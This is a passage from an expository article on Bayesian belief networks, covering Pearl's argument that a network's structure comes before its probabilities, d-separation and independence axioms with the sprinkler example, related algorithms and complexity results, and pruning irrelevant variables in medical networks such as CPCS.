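# What the structure of a belief network can tell us before any probabilities are assessed

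## Belief networks and the claim that structure comes first

A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a diagram of arrows between uncertain quantities, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. An arrow marks a direct influence, and the tables specify how strong the influences are. People use these networks to diagnose patients and faulty machines, recognise speech, and plan under uncertainty. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, did the most to develop the modern form and coined the name "Bayesian network" in 1985. His survey *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014) traces the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who used similar diagrams in 1921.

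Pearl also claimed that a network's structure (the diagram without its tables) is already a store of knowledge, and a more basic one than its parameters (the numbers in the tables).

### The sprinkler network

*Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) introduces the subject with an example that recurs in much of the literature. It has five variables and five arrows, each running from one variable to another that it directly affects. The season affects whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Sprinkler and rain both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether the pavement is slippery.

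Each variable is a node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, so sprinkler and rain are the parents of wet. A node's descendants are all the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forwards, so the descendants of rain are wet and slippery. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting node.

The diagram has no arrow from season to slippery because whoever drew it judged that the season affects slipperiness only through other variables in the diagram, ultimately through wetness. Pearl and Russell note that one could add a direct arrow if the pavement might freeze. A diagram's assumptions therefore lie mostly in its missing arrows, and adding an arrow removes an assumption.

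The table for each variable gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Suppose each of the five variables has two values, so the season is either dry or rainy. The table then needs only one number per combination, because the two probabilities sum to 1.

| Variable | Parents | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Season | none | 1 |
| Sprinkler | season | 2 |
| Rain | season | 2 |
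| Wet | sprinkler, rain | 4 |
| Slippery | wet | 2 |

The total is 11. The alternative is a joint table, which lists a probability for each of the 32 possible states of the five variables together. Since these probabilities must add up to one, only 31 need to be specified. Pearl and Russell point out that the joint table grows exponentially with the number of variables, while the network's tables grow only linearly so long as the number of parents stays bounded. For example, a network of 30 two-valued variables with at most three parents each needs no more than 240 numbers, compared with over a billion for the joint table.

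The product formula recovers the joint table from the small ones:

P(x1, ..., xn) = product of P(xi | parents of xi), for i from 1 to n

For the sprinkler network it reads:

P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

The formula comes from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any variables in any order. It multiplies the probability of the first variable by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. The last factor here would be the probability of slippery given all four other variables, but the network conditions it only on wet. The network also drops the sprinkler from the factor for rain, and the season from the factor for wet. The whole saving, 20 numbers out of 31, comes from judging that the dropped variables are irrelevant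 once those kept in the factor are known.

Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, considers an expert who tries to describe three variables by giving the joint probabilities of each pair. The three sets of numbers will normally contradict one another, and if the expert gives only two pairs, many different models fit. A belief network avoids both problems by using one table for each variable, containing its probabilities given its parents. Any numbers between zero and one will do, provided each distribution adds up to one, and together the tables determine exactly one joint distribution. The expert can therefore settle the structure first and fill in the tables later without creating inconsistencies.

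### Conditional independence and the three ways arrows meet

The judgements that something does not matter have an exact form. X is independent of Y given Z when

P(x | y, z) = P(x | z)

for all values x, y and z such that y and z can occur together. For someone who already knows Z, learning Y does not change the probabilities of X. In the sprinkler network, slippery is independent of season, sprinkler and rain given wet. In general each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, and Pearl and Russell note that this statement and the product formula are equivalent: each implies the other.

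Two arrows can meet at a middle variable in three ways. In a chain they run the same way, as in rain → wet → slippery. Rain and slipperiness are dependent, but they become independent for someone who knows whether the pavement is wet. A fork has both arrows leaving the middle, as in sprinkler ← season → rain. A running sprinkler is a sign of the dry season and hence of no rain, though only for someone who does not know the season. (This assumes that people set the sprinkler in advance by the season and don't look out of the window.)

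The third arrangement is the collider, where the arrows meet head to head, as in sprinkler → wet ← rain. It behaves the opposite way from the other two, because independent causes become dependent once someone observes their common effect. Pearl and Russell give the example of two fair coins and a bell that rings whenever either comes up heads. Before anyone hears the bell, the coins are independent. If the bell rings, three equally likely outcomes remain (both heads, only the first, only the second), so the probability that the first coin is heads is 2/3. If the second coin is then found to be tails, the first must be heads, but if the second is heads, that accounts for the bell, and the probability that the first is heads drops back to 1/2.

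Researchers in artificial intelligence call this drop explaining away. Statisticians know the same pattern as Berkson's paradox, a form of selection bias. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of a later book, Pearl gives the example of a graduate school that admits students who have either high grades or special musical talent. Among its students, the two will be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the general population, because a student with low grades must have been admitted for musical talent.

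Observing a consequence of the collider has the same effect as observing the collider itself. For example, learning that the pavement is slippery links sprinkler and rain, just as learning that it is wet does. The d-separation rule combines the three cases so that one can check any pair of variables in a diagram of any size.

The independences in the diagram hold for every set of numbers in the tables, but the dependences hold only for almost every set, since particular numbers can happen to cancel. The diagram also does not show whether a dependence is positive or negative. If the bell rings only when the coins match, the arrows stay the same, but after a ring, heads on the second coin makes heads on the first certain. Under the earlier rule, it made heads on the first less likely.

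### Pearl's argument that dependence is more basic than numbers

In his 1986 paper, Pearl argued that textbooks distort how people reason when they treat probabilistic knowledge as a joint distribution from which everything else, including what depends on what, follows by arithmetic. For n two-valued variables, that distribution is a table with 2^n entries, which no one could store for large n. People also quickly judge how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a certain complication, though calculating this from the table would take two enormous sums. Yet they hesitate over the probability that many things are all true together, which is a single entry in the table.

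According to Pearl, a person who is reluctant to estimate the probability of one thing given another can usually say "with ease" whether the two are dependent. People also judge the three-place relation, whether X bears on Y given Z, with "clarity, conviction, and consistency". This would be odd if these judgments rested on numerical probabilities, since the textbook definition requires comparing those numbers to test for independence. Pearl concluded that dependence and conditional dependence are more basic to human reasoning than numerical values. A graph is the natural way to write this knowledge down because people already talk of direct and indirect influence, and of one fact shielding another. Pearl made much the same argument more briefly in an earlier conference paper, *Bayesian Networks* (1985).

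Pearl offers little psychological evidence for this, since he appeals to what readers will recognise in themselves and reports no experiment. Exact independence is also a strong claim. Autumn leaves make a dry pavement slippery too, so season and slipperiness are probably not quite independent given wetness. People who readily call them independent mean that the remaining dependence is small enough to neglect. Approximate independence may be all a reasoning program needs. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, describe the benefit of knowing what is irrelevant as "permission to ignore", because it lets a system act on local information.

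The argument also addressed a practical problem. Researchers at the time built expert systems by interviewing specialists, who, Darwiche recalls in *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, were reportedly uncomfortable committing to numerical degrees of belief. Critics asked where the numbers would come from and what would happen if someone changed a 0.90 to a 0.95.

Pearl had a partial reply to the second question. An independence that the expert has drawn into the diagram remains part of the model "no matter how carelessly the numbers are assigned". The table for slippery has rows only for wet and not wet, so no number entered in it can make rain relevant to slipperiness for a person who knows that the pavement is wet. Pearl repeated the point in the 2014 survey, writing that independences "forever remain robust to numerical imprecision".

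The reply is correct, but it covers only the independences. It doesn't show how far the probability of rain will move when a 0.90 becomes a 0.95. Mistaken independences also hold whatever the numbers are. If the expert forgot about ice, no choice of numbers in the remaining tables will restore a direct effect of the season. History suggests that such mistakes matter in practice. *Probabilistic Reasoning with Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2025) describes the diagnostic programs of the 1960s, whose designers assumed that exactly one hypothesis was true and that all findings were independent given that hypothesis. These programs did well on small, clear-cut problems. In larger domains the assumptions were often badly wrong, and the programs performed poorly as a result.

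### The diagram as a knowledge base

Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), published two years after the paper, has sections entitled "Markov Network as a Knowledge Base" and "Bayesian Network as a Knowledge Base". (A Markov network is the counterpart with plain lines instead of arrows.) Darwiche traces the term "knowledge base" to a proposal that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made in the late 1950s. McCarthy proposed that a system should have two parts, a store of knowledge about the world and a general-purpose reasoner that uses the store to answer questions. Only the store would have to change if the subject changed from medicine to engine repair. McCarthy wanted the store to consist of sentences in logic, but Pearl used a network instead.

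A network suits the role because its arrows describe the world without fixing the direction of reasoning. Pearl and Russell stress the contrast with rule-based systems, whose links prescribe the direction of inference. A program can use the same sprinkler diagram to reason forwards from the sprinkler to wet pavement, backwards from a slip to its likely cause, or sideways between two causes. Once the tables are in place, the answers are probabilities, which can take a lot of computation in large networks.

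Some of the reasoning can be done without tables. *Markov and Bayesian Networks*, the chapter of the 1988 book that contains both sections, presents axioms for deriving new independences from known ones by what Pearl calls "nonnumeric, logical manipulations". The chapter's epigraph, "Probability is not really about numbers; it is about the structure of reasoning," comes from Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory of uncertainty.

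### The order of the variables

Pearl himself pointed out the main difficulty for this view, which is that a network's structure depends on the order in which its variables are considered. To build a network, one puts the variables in some order and gives each one, as parents, the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. Any order yields a correct network, but some orders produce many more arrows than others. Pearl's example is a row of independent coins and a detector that goes off if any of them shows heads. If there are ten coins and they come first, the network has 10 arrows, one from each coin to the detector. If the detector comes first, the network has 55 arrows, because the coins are dependent given the detector and every variable ends up connected to every other.

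The same thing happens to the sprinkler network. In his later chapter, Pearl invites readers to rebuild it in the order slippery, season, sprinkler, rain, wet. The result has 9 of the 10 possible arrows, and its tables need 23 numbers where the original needed 11. The new network is still correct, because the order doesn't change which variables are independent in the distribution, but the graph no longer shows all the independences. For example, sprinkler and rain are still independent given the season, but an arrow now joins them.

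A network's structure depends heavily on the order chosen for its variables. If that order is arbitrary, it is hard to see how structure can be the fundamental part of what people know. Pearl replied in 1986 that people put causes before effects and, because they broadly agree on what causes what, arrive at the same diagram. He speculated that human communication as we know it would be impossible without this shared convention.

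The reply is plausible for coins and sprinklers. It is weaker where people disagree about causes, or where two things go together and nobody knows why. It also changes the original claim, because people's ease in judging independence now seems to come from their causal knowledge. Pearl came to accept this. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* treats judgements of independence as by-products of stored causal knowledge, reliable only when anchored in it. On this view, structure still comes before numbers, but after causal knowledge. In a footnote, Pearl admits to having been as "guilty" as the statisticians of putting independence at the centre.

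Some questions about the pavement can therefore be answered without probability tables. For example, if we already know that the pavement is wet, learning whether it rained doesn't change the probability that it is slippery, whatever the tables contain. Other questions do need the tables, such as whether rain or the sprinkler is more likely to have wet the pavement. Still others can't be answered even with complete tables unless we also read the arrows as causes, which is how we can tell that finding the sprinkler running is evidence of a dry season but switching it on by hand is not. We call a question structural if its answer is the same for every set of parameters that the structure allows. How many of the questions that people bring to a belief network in a clinic, a courtroom or a study of an AI agent's incentives are structural, and what must be added to answer the rest?

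## Reading independences from one expert's diagram

The simplest kind of structural question is whether one variable is independent of another, given what we already know. We can answer it from the arrows alone, using a rule called d-separation. Pearl and colleagues illustrate the rule with an imaginary expert who describes five variables, numbered 1 to 5. The expert's diagram has the same shape as the sprinkler network, so 1 can stand for the season, 2 for the sprinkler, 3 for rain, 4 for wet pavement and 5 for slippery pavement.

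They write I(X, Z, Y) for "X is independent of Y given Z", with the known variables in the middle. The expert takes the variables in order, as before, and names parents for each that make the other earlier variables irrelevant:

- I(2, 1, nothing)
- I(3, 1, 2): given the season, the sprinkler has no bearing on rain.
- I(4, 23, 1): given the sprinkler and rain, the season has no bearing on wetness.
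- I(5, 4, 123): given wetness, nothing earlier has any bearing on slipperiness.

The first statement asserts no independence, because only the season comes before the sprinkler. So the expert has made three judgements and given no numbers. Drawing an arrow to each variable from each of its named parents gives the sprinkler network.

Someone may now ask about a combination the expert never mentioned. If we know the season, the sprinkler setting and whether the pavement is wet, is rain independent of whether the pavement is slippery? In symbols, does I(3, 124, 5) follow from the list?

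### The d-separation rule

A path is a sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Given a set Z of known variables, a path is active if it meets two conditions:

1. Every collider on the path is in Z or has a descendant in Z.
2. Every other variable on the path is outside Z.

If a path fails either condition, Z blocks it. Z d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. X, Y and Z can be single variables or sets, as long as they don't overlap.

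Two paths lead from rain to slipperiness: 3 → 4 → 5 and 3 ← 1 → 2 → 4 → 5. Both pass through wetness, which is in Z and is not a collider on either path. Z therefore blocks both paths, so rain no longer matters to slipperiness once Z is known.

A variable can be a collider on one path and not on another. Wetness is a collider on 2 → 4 ← 3 but not on 3 → 4 → 5, so observing it opens the first path and closes the second. We therefore have to apply the rule to each path separately, and can't label a variable as blocking or not blocking for the whole diagram.

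The sprinkler and rain show how extra knowledge can undo an independence. Two paths connect them, 2 ← 1 → 3 through the season and 2 → 4 ← 3 through wetness. If we know only the season, Z is {1}, which blocks the first path. The second is also blocked, because 4 is a collider and neither it nor its descendant 5 is in Z. So {1} separates the sprinkler from rain. If we then learn that the pavement is slippery, Z becomes {1, 5}. This set doesn't separate them, because it contains a descendant of the collider, which makes the second path active.

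The five variables form ten pairs. For each pair, we can ask whether the two variables are independent given each of eight possible sets of known variables, which makes 80 questions. The diagram guarantees independence in 16 of them, and all 16 guarantees follow from three judgements.

The rule also identifies a Markov blanket for each variable, which is a set of other variables that, once known, makes all the rest irrelevant to it. Pearl and colleagues show that a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents always form one. For the sprinkler, the blanket is the season, wetness and rain. Rain is included because of explaining away, even though no arrow joins it to the sprinkler.

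### Deriving the same answers from axioms

One can also work from the expert's list without a diagram, using general axioms about independence. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in the late 1980s, lists four such axioms and a fifth that needs an extra assumption. In the table, YW means Y and W taken together.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | I(X, Z, Y) ⇒ I(Y, Z, X) | If Y has no bearing on X, then X has no bearing on Y. |
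| Decomposition | I(X, Z, YW) ⇒ I(X, Z, Y) | If two facts together are irrelevant, each is irrelevant by itself. |
| Weak union | I(X, Z, YW) ⇒ I(X, ZY, W) | If two facts together are irrelevant, learning one doesn't make the other relevant. |
| Contraction | I(X, Z, Y) and I(X, ZY, W) ⇒ I(X, Z, YW) | If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant after we learn Y, the two together are irrelevant. |
| Intersection | I(X, ZY, W) and I(X, ZW, Y) ⇒ I(X, Z, YW) | If each fact is irrelevant to someone who knows the other, the two together are irrelevant. |

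The first four hold in every probability distribution. Any relation that obeys them is called a semi-graphoid, and Verma and Pearl point out that certain dependencies between the columns of a database obey them too. Weak union and contraction are the most substantive of the four. Together they mean that learning an irrelevant fact does not change whether other facts are relevant.

Intersection holds only if the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Suppose two displays show the same thermometer reading, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. Once someone has read either display, the other gives them no more information about whether it will snow. Intersection would then imply that the two displays together give no information about snow, which is false. The axiom fails because some combinations, such as 20 °C with 20 °F, can't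 occur.

As an example of a derivation, take the claim that the season has no bearing on slipperiness for someone who knows about the sprinkler and rain, I(1, 23, 5). The expert's list does not contain it, but it follows in five steps:

1. The expert's last statement is I(5, 4, 123). Weak union moves 2 and 3 to the middle, giving I(5, 234, 1).
2. Symmetry turns this into I(1, 234, 5).
3. Symmetry turns the expert's third statement, I(4, 23, 1), into I(1, 23, 4).
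4. Contraction combines the results of steps 2 and 3 into I(1, 23, 45).
5. Decomposition drops the 4, leaving I(1, 23, 5).

With d-separation, a reader can check the same claim by glancing at the diagram. The paths from season to slipperiness are 1 → 2 → 4 → 5 and 1 → 3 → 4 → 5. Knowing about the sprinkler blocks the first, and knowing about rain blocks the second. The earlier query, I(3, 124, 5), follows from weak union and symmetry alone, but someone working from the axioms has to find the right steps. If a claim is false, they may keep looking for a derivation that doesn't exist.

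### What the theorems guarantee

Three theorems connect the diagram to the expert's list. Soundness means that every d-separation in the diagram is an independence in every distribution that fits the list. By the closure theorem, the d-separations are exactly the statements derivable from the list with the four axioms. Completeness means that every independence the list implies appears as a d-separation in the diagram.

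Soundness means that every independence the expert reads from the diagram by d-separation follows from the list. Completeness means that if d-separation doesn't find an independence, some set of probability tables fits the list but violates that independence, so no other way of reading the arrows could establish it. These guarantees depend on the expert's statements being true and on the list having one statement per variable, since the four axioms miss some consequences of arbitrary lists.

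Verma and Pearl prove soundness by adding one variable at a time. Suppose that d-separation is sound for the diagram without its last variable, n, and that Z separates both n and some set X from Y in the full diagram. None of n's parents can be in Y, since the arrow between them would be an active path. Z must also separate Y from any parent of n that is outside Z, because an active path from Y to that parent could continue along the arrow to n. Since d-separation is sound for the smaller diagram, X and these parents are independent of Y given Z. The expert has also stated that n is independent of everything earlier given its parents. These two facts imply, by contraction, that n is independent of Y given Z. The cases where n is in Z or doesn't appear in the separation statement need similar arguments.

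The argument uses no properties of probability beyond the four axioms, so soundness and closure hold for any notion of relevance that satisfies those axioms. The proof of completeness relies on probability itself, because it requires constructing distributions that violate the independences the diagram doesn't show.

The theorems are more than thirty years old, but researchers are still finding new proofs. In *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets*, Di Guardia, Ehrhard and colleagues (2026) translate belief networks into linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption, and obtain a pictorial proof of soundness that they call "extremely simple". Sargsyan (2026) verified all five axioms and a form of soundness for any finite diagram in the proof checker Cubical Agda. For sets of variables, Sargsyan's theorem concerns interventions, where someone sets a variable instead of observing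 it. The machine-checked version for observations covers the basic patterns of chain, fork and collider.

### Checking a large diagram

The definition refers to every path between two variables, and there can be a great many. In the sprinkler network, two paths from season to wetness form a diamond. If we join 20 such diamonds end to end, the diagram has only 61 variables and 80 arrows, but more than a million paths from one end to the other.

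Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, also a paper from the late 1980s, give an algorithm that avoids listing the paths. It takes a starting variable and a set Z, and finds everything that Z separates from the start:

1. Mark every variable that is in Z or has a descendant in Z, by walking backwards up the arrows from Z.
2. From the starting variable, spread outwards along the arrows in either direction.
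3. On arriving at a variable v from u, continue to another neighbour w only if v is a marked collider between u and w, or is not a collider there and lies outside Z.
4. When the search can go no further, the variables that it has not reached, leaving out Z, are the ones that Z separates from the start.

For example, suppose the search starts at the sprinkler with Z = {1}. Only the season is marked. The search reaches the season but can't pass through it, because the season is in Z and isn't a collider. It also reaches wetness and continues to slipperiness, but it can't go from wetness to rain, because wetness is an unmarked collider between the sprinkler and rain. Rain is the only variable the search doesn't reach. With Z = {1, 5}, walking backwards from slipperiness marks the whole diagram. The search can now go through wetness to rain, so nothing is separate from the sprinkler.

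The algorithm tracks the arrows it has crossed as well as the variables it has visited, because how it reaches a variable determines where it may go next. It does a fixed amount of work per arrow, so its running time is proportional to the number of arrows. Geiger and colleagues use the same search, with a small addition, to find which probability tables a calculation needs.

Another test gives the same answers and is easier to do by hand. To check whether Z separates X from Y:

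1. Delete any variable that has no arrows out of it and is not in X, Y or Z. Repeat until there are none left to delete.
2. Delete every arrow that leaves a variable in Z.
3. Z separates X from Y exactly if no connection between them remains.

When we test whether the sprinkler and rain are independent given the season, the first step deletes slipperiness and then wetness. The second deletes both arrows out of the season, which leaves the sprinkler and rain unconnected. If we also know that the pavement is slippery, the first step deletes nothing, and the sprinkler and rain stay connected through wetness. For the original question, I(3, 124, 5), the second step deletes the only arrow into slipperiness, so slipperiness is isolated.

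The test works because deleting the arrows out of a known variable breaks every chain and fork through it but leaves colliders intact, since their arrows point inwards. Deleting the irrelevant end variables removes every collider with nothing from X, Y or Z at or below it. If a surviving collider has only X or Y below it, and nothing from Z, the arrows leading down from it complete an active path anyway.

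Acid and de Campos (2013), in *An Algorithm for Finding Minimum d-Separating Sets in Belief Networks*, start from a third equivalent test, developed by the statistician Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues. The test keeps only X, Y, Z and their ancestors, joins any two parents of a common child with a line, and ignores the direction of the arrows. Z separates X from Y if every route between them in the resulting graph passes through Z. They use this test to find the smallest set that separates two variables. They prove that this set contains only ancestors of the two variables, which greatly narrows the search.

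A small separating set is useful for checking an expert's diagram against data. The check takes pairs of variables with no arrow between them and tests whether the predicted independence holds. If the separating set contains five two-valued variables, the data must be split into 32 groups, and some will have few cases. Acid and de Campos give an example with 11 variables and 45 such pairs. When each pair is separated by the parents of the later variable, 30 of the tests condition on one variable and 5 on five. With the smallest sets, 40 tests condition on nothing and the other 5 on one variable.

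### When the numbers cancel

A "no" from d-separation is less firm than a "yes", since particular numbers can cancel.

Suppose that in the dry season the sprinkler is on with probability 0.8 and it rains with probability 0.2, while in the rainy season these numbers are reversed. The pavement is wet if either happens, so it stays dry with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in both seasons. Whether the pavement is wet is therefore independent of the season, even though two active paths connect them. If we raise the dry-season sprinkler probability to 0.81, they become dependent, because the chance of wet pavement is then 84.8% in the dry season and still 84% in the rainy one.

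A distribution is faithful to a diagram if its only independences are the ones that the diagram shows. Pearl and colleagues report that every diagram has at least one faithful distribution. *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Aghamov, Baier and colleagues, 2025) cites a stronger result, which Meek proved in 1995, that the tables that produce extra independences have measure zero. If the numbers were chosen at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact cancellation would be zero. In the example, a cancellation requires the probabilities of no sprinkler and of no rain to have exactly the same product in both seasons. This is one equation in four numbers, and almost all choices of the numbers violate it.

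It's a strong result, but people don't choose probabilities at random, and some systems are designed to make the effects cancel. A gardener who wants the ground equally wet all year will adjust the sprinkler until the season makes no difference, and a good thermostat does the same for indoor temperature. Near-cancellations are also a problem, and they don't have measure zero. Detecting the difference between 84.8% and 84% would take tens of thousands of days of records, so anyone who inferred the diagram from data could easily miss the connection.

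For some distributions, no diagram can show exactly the independences that hold. If a bell rings only when two fair coins match, hearing it doesn't help predict how either coin landed, so each pair of the three variables is independent. A diagram that showed all three independences would have no arrows, and would wrongly imply that knowing about both the bell and one coin doesn't help predict the other coin. Any correct diagram must therefore omit some of the independences. Pearl and colleagues accept this limitation because a scheme that could represent every pattern of independence would need far too much storage.

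### Knowing that a variable is a function of its parents

Sometimes an expert knows that a variable's parents completely determine its value. This reveals further independences, even if the expert can't say how they determine it.

To see this, add a sixth variable to the sprinkler network, for whether the pavement looks dark, with an arrow into it from wetness. Suppose someone knows whether the sprinkler was on and whether it rained, but hasn't seen the pavement. Learning that it looks dark would normally still be evidence that it is slippery, because something else could have wet it, such as someone washing a car. But if the sprinkler and rain fully determine wetness, this person can in principle already work out whether the pavement is wet, so its colour adds nothing. Ordinary d-separation misses this independence because wetness, the only variable on the path between darkness and slipperiness,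 hasn't itself been observed.

Pearl and colleagues add a third condition for an active path, which is that Z does not determine the value of any variable on it. They call the extended rule D-separation, with a capital D. (Verma and Pearl call it ID-separation.) The extended rule is also sound and complete, meaning that it finds all and only the independences that follow from the expert's list together with knowledge of which variables are functions of their parents.

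We can find more independences if we know the function itself. If either the sprinkler or rain is enough to wet the pavement, rain makes no difference to wetness once we know the sprinkler is on. This independence holds only when the sprinkler is on, and it depends on the contents of the table for wetness, so we can't find it with either rule.

### Separation without probabilities

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, give d-separation a meaning that doesn't involve probabilities at all. They treat the diagram as a kind of program, in which each variable gets its value from a function of its parents and a private term that stands for everything the diagram leaves out. To define whether Z separates u from v, they imagine an experimenter who tries to change u while keeping Z fixed:

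1. The experimenter changes the value of u by altering its private term, or those of ancestors that can reach it without passing through Z.
2. If this disturbs a variable in Z, the experimenter repairs it by altering its private term, or those of ancestors that can reach it without passing through Z. Repairs may disturb other variables in Z, which then need repairs of their own.
3. The process ends when every variable in Z is back at its original value and u still has its new one.

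Zhang and colleagues call u and v semantically separated if v ends with the value it started with for every choice of functions, starting values and repairs. They proved that u and v are semantically separated exactly when Z d-separates them, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Rocq.

The definition makes colliders easier to understand. Suppose the sprinkler is on, it isn't raining, and the experimenter must keep the pavement wet. Turning the sprinkler off dries the pavement, and the experimenter can wet it again by making it rain. This changes the value of rain, so the sprinkler and rain are not separated given wetness. If only the season has to stay fixed, turning the sprinkler off disturbs nothing in Z, so no repair is needed and rain stays as it was.

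The match with d-separation holds only if repairs are local. In the diagram u → a → b ← v, with a and b both fixed, a change to u may disturb a and, through it, b. If the experimenter could repair b by changing v, u and v would count as connected, although a blocks the path between them. The definition rules out this repair and requires the experimenter to restore a, which returns b to its old value.

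Zhang and colleagues concede that the definition is "somewhat intricate", and they don't propose it as a faster test. It is interesting because it shows that d-separation is a fact about which variables can affect which, before anyone assigns a probability. The definition assumes that the arrows represent mechanisms. The older theorems don't need this assumption, so they also apply to the awkward but correct network produced by putting slipperiness first.

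### Independence over time

The gap between structural and numerical questions becomes much wider when a network runs over time. A dynamic Bayesian network has one diagram for the first time step and another that shows how each later step depends on the one before it. The same probability tables apply at every later step. Aghamov and colleagues studied how hard it is to determine whether an independence holds at some time or at all times. One of their examples is a computer system that handles public and secret information. Its designers may want to know whether the public output is always independent of the secret output, given the public input. In the paper's diagram, d-separation shows that it is.

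A computer can always answer the structural version of such questions, although it may take a long time. Aghamov and colleagues construct a family of networks in which a path between two variables is open only at time steps divisible by each of the first few prime numbers. With 34 variables and the primes up to 11, the pattern repeats only every 2,310 steps, and the period grows exponentially with the number of variables. They prove that these structural questions are NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that answers all of them. There is a fast method for diagrams in which every arrow of the first step also appears within each later step. In these diagrams, the independences stop changing once the number of steps reaches the square of the number of variables.

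In the numerical version, the tables are given and the task is to decide whether two variables are ever exactly independent. Aghamov and colleagues show that this is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, an old question about whether a sequence ever reaches zero, where each term is a fixed combination of the preceding ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. For any such sequence, they build a network in which one variable, Y, is a fair coin toss at every step. Learning the result of the toss changes the probability of another variable, X, by the current term of the sequence times a positive factor, so X and Y are independent exactly when that term is zero.

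Mathematicians can solve the Skolem problem when each term depends on at most four earlier ones. Beyond that, *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) calls the question of whether any algorithm can solve it "stubbornly open". So nobody has a method guaranteed to answer the numerical question for every network. The difficulty comes from exact cancellation, which doesn't matter for the structural question because the answer depends only on whether an active path exists.

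Meek showed that such cancellations are rare in ordinary networks, but it isn't yet known whether they are as rare in dynamic ones. The proof relies on choosing the tables so that influence passes along a single path and every other variable is independent of the rest. In a dynamic network, the same tables recur at every step, so adjusting them for one part of a path also changes the other parts.

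## Removing the irrelevant parts of a medical network

A doctor usually asks a medical network about a few diseases in one patient, and much of the network does not affect the answer. The arrows show which parts a program can leave out. This matters because exact calculation in a large network can take many minutes or need more memory than the computer has. CPCS, a network for internal medicine with 422 variables, is a standard test case.

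CPCS grew out of a program for testing medical students. In the mid-1980s, R. Parker and R. Miller built a store of medical knowledge that could generate simulated patients with liver and bile disease. Pradhan, Provan and colleagues converted it into a belief network with 448 variables and 908 arrows, as they describe in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013; originally 1994). For its tests, *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* uses a later version with 422 variables and 867 arrows. *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Lin and Druzdzel 2013; originally 1997) reports that 14 of the 422 variables describe diseases, 33 describe the patient's history and risk factors, and 375 describe findings.

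Diseases in CPCS have four levels: absent, mild, moderate and severe. A four-level variable with five four-level parents would normally need 3 × 4^5 = 3,072 numbers. Pradhan and colleagues reduced this to 60 with a rule they call a noisy-MAX, which assumes that each cause acts independently and that the effect takes the most severe level any one cause produces. With two levels, the rule becomes the noisy-OR. If two diseases produce a symptom with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, a patient with both has it with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Another number, the leak, is the probability that the symptom appears when all the causes in the network are absent.

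### Why calculating is hard and pruning is easy

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in belief networks is NP-hard in general. The reason is that a logic puzzle can be turned into a network. Each statement in the puzzle becomes a variable that is equally likely to be true or false, and each rule becomes a variable that is true if the statements satisfy it. A chain of further variables combines the rules, so that the last one is true only if all the rules hold. The puzzle has a solution exactly when this last variable has a nonzero probability of being true, so a fast method for all networks would solve every such puzzle quickly. Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating the probabilities is NP-hard too.

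For exact methods, the cost depends mainly on how densely the diagram is connected. The widely used clustering algorithm groups the variables into overlapping clusters and stores a joint table for each, so the largest cluster largely determines the time and memory. *An Evaluation of Structural Parameters for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) defines the usual measure of connectedness, called induced width or treewidth. To calculate it:

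1. Join parents of a common child and ignore the arrows' directions, as in Lauritzen's test for d-separation.
2. Put the variables in some order and remove them one at a time, starting from the last. Before removing a variable, join all its remaining neighbours to one another.
3. Record the largest number of remaining neighbours that any variable had when its turn came.
4. The induced width is the smallest such number over all possible orders.

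Finding the best order is NP-hard, but simple rules of thumb usually give a reasonable one. *Cutset Sampling for Bayesian Networks* (2011) reports a width of 22 and an exact calculation time of about 50 minutes for a 422-variable version of CPCS. A width of 22 means a table over 23 variables, which has more than eight million entries even if each variable has only two values.

Finding the irrelevant parts takes much less computation. The search by Geiger and colleagues runs in time proportional to the number of arrows, and CPCS has fewer than a thousand.

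### Pruning a chest-clinic network

Lin and Druzdzel explain the pruning steps on a network of eight variables, which Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter introduced in 1988:

- a → b: a recent trip to Asia (a) affects the chance of tuberculosis (b).
- e ← f → g: smoking (f) affects the chances of lung cancer (e) and bronchitis (g).
- b → c ← e: c records whether the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer.
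- c → d: either disease affects the chest X-ray (d).
- c → h ← g: either disease, or bronchitis, can cause breathlessness (h).

Suppose a doctor knows whether the patient smokes and what the X-ray shows, and wants the probabilities of tuberculosis and lung cancer. In the terms of the pruning methods, d and f are the evidence, and b and e are the targets. The product formula gives:

P(b, e, d, f) = sum over a, c, g, h of P(a) P(b | a) P(f) P(e | f) P(c | b, e) P(d | c) P(g | f) P(h | c, g)

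Dividing this by P(d, f) gives the answer. Breathlessness appears only in the last factor, and its probabilities add up to one whatever c and g are, so the factor disappears. Bronchitis then appears only in P(g | f), which disappears for the same reason. Both are barren nodes, meaning that neither they nor any of their descendants are evidence or targets. Ross Shachter introduced the idea in 1986.

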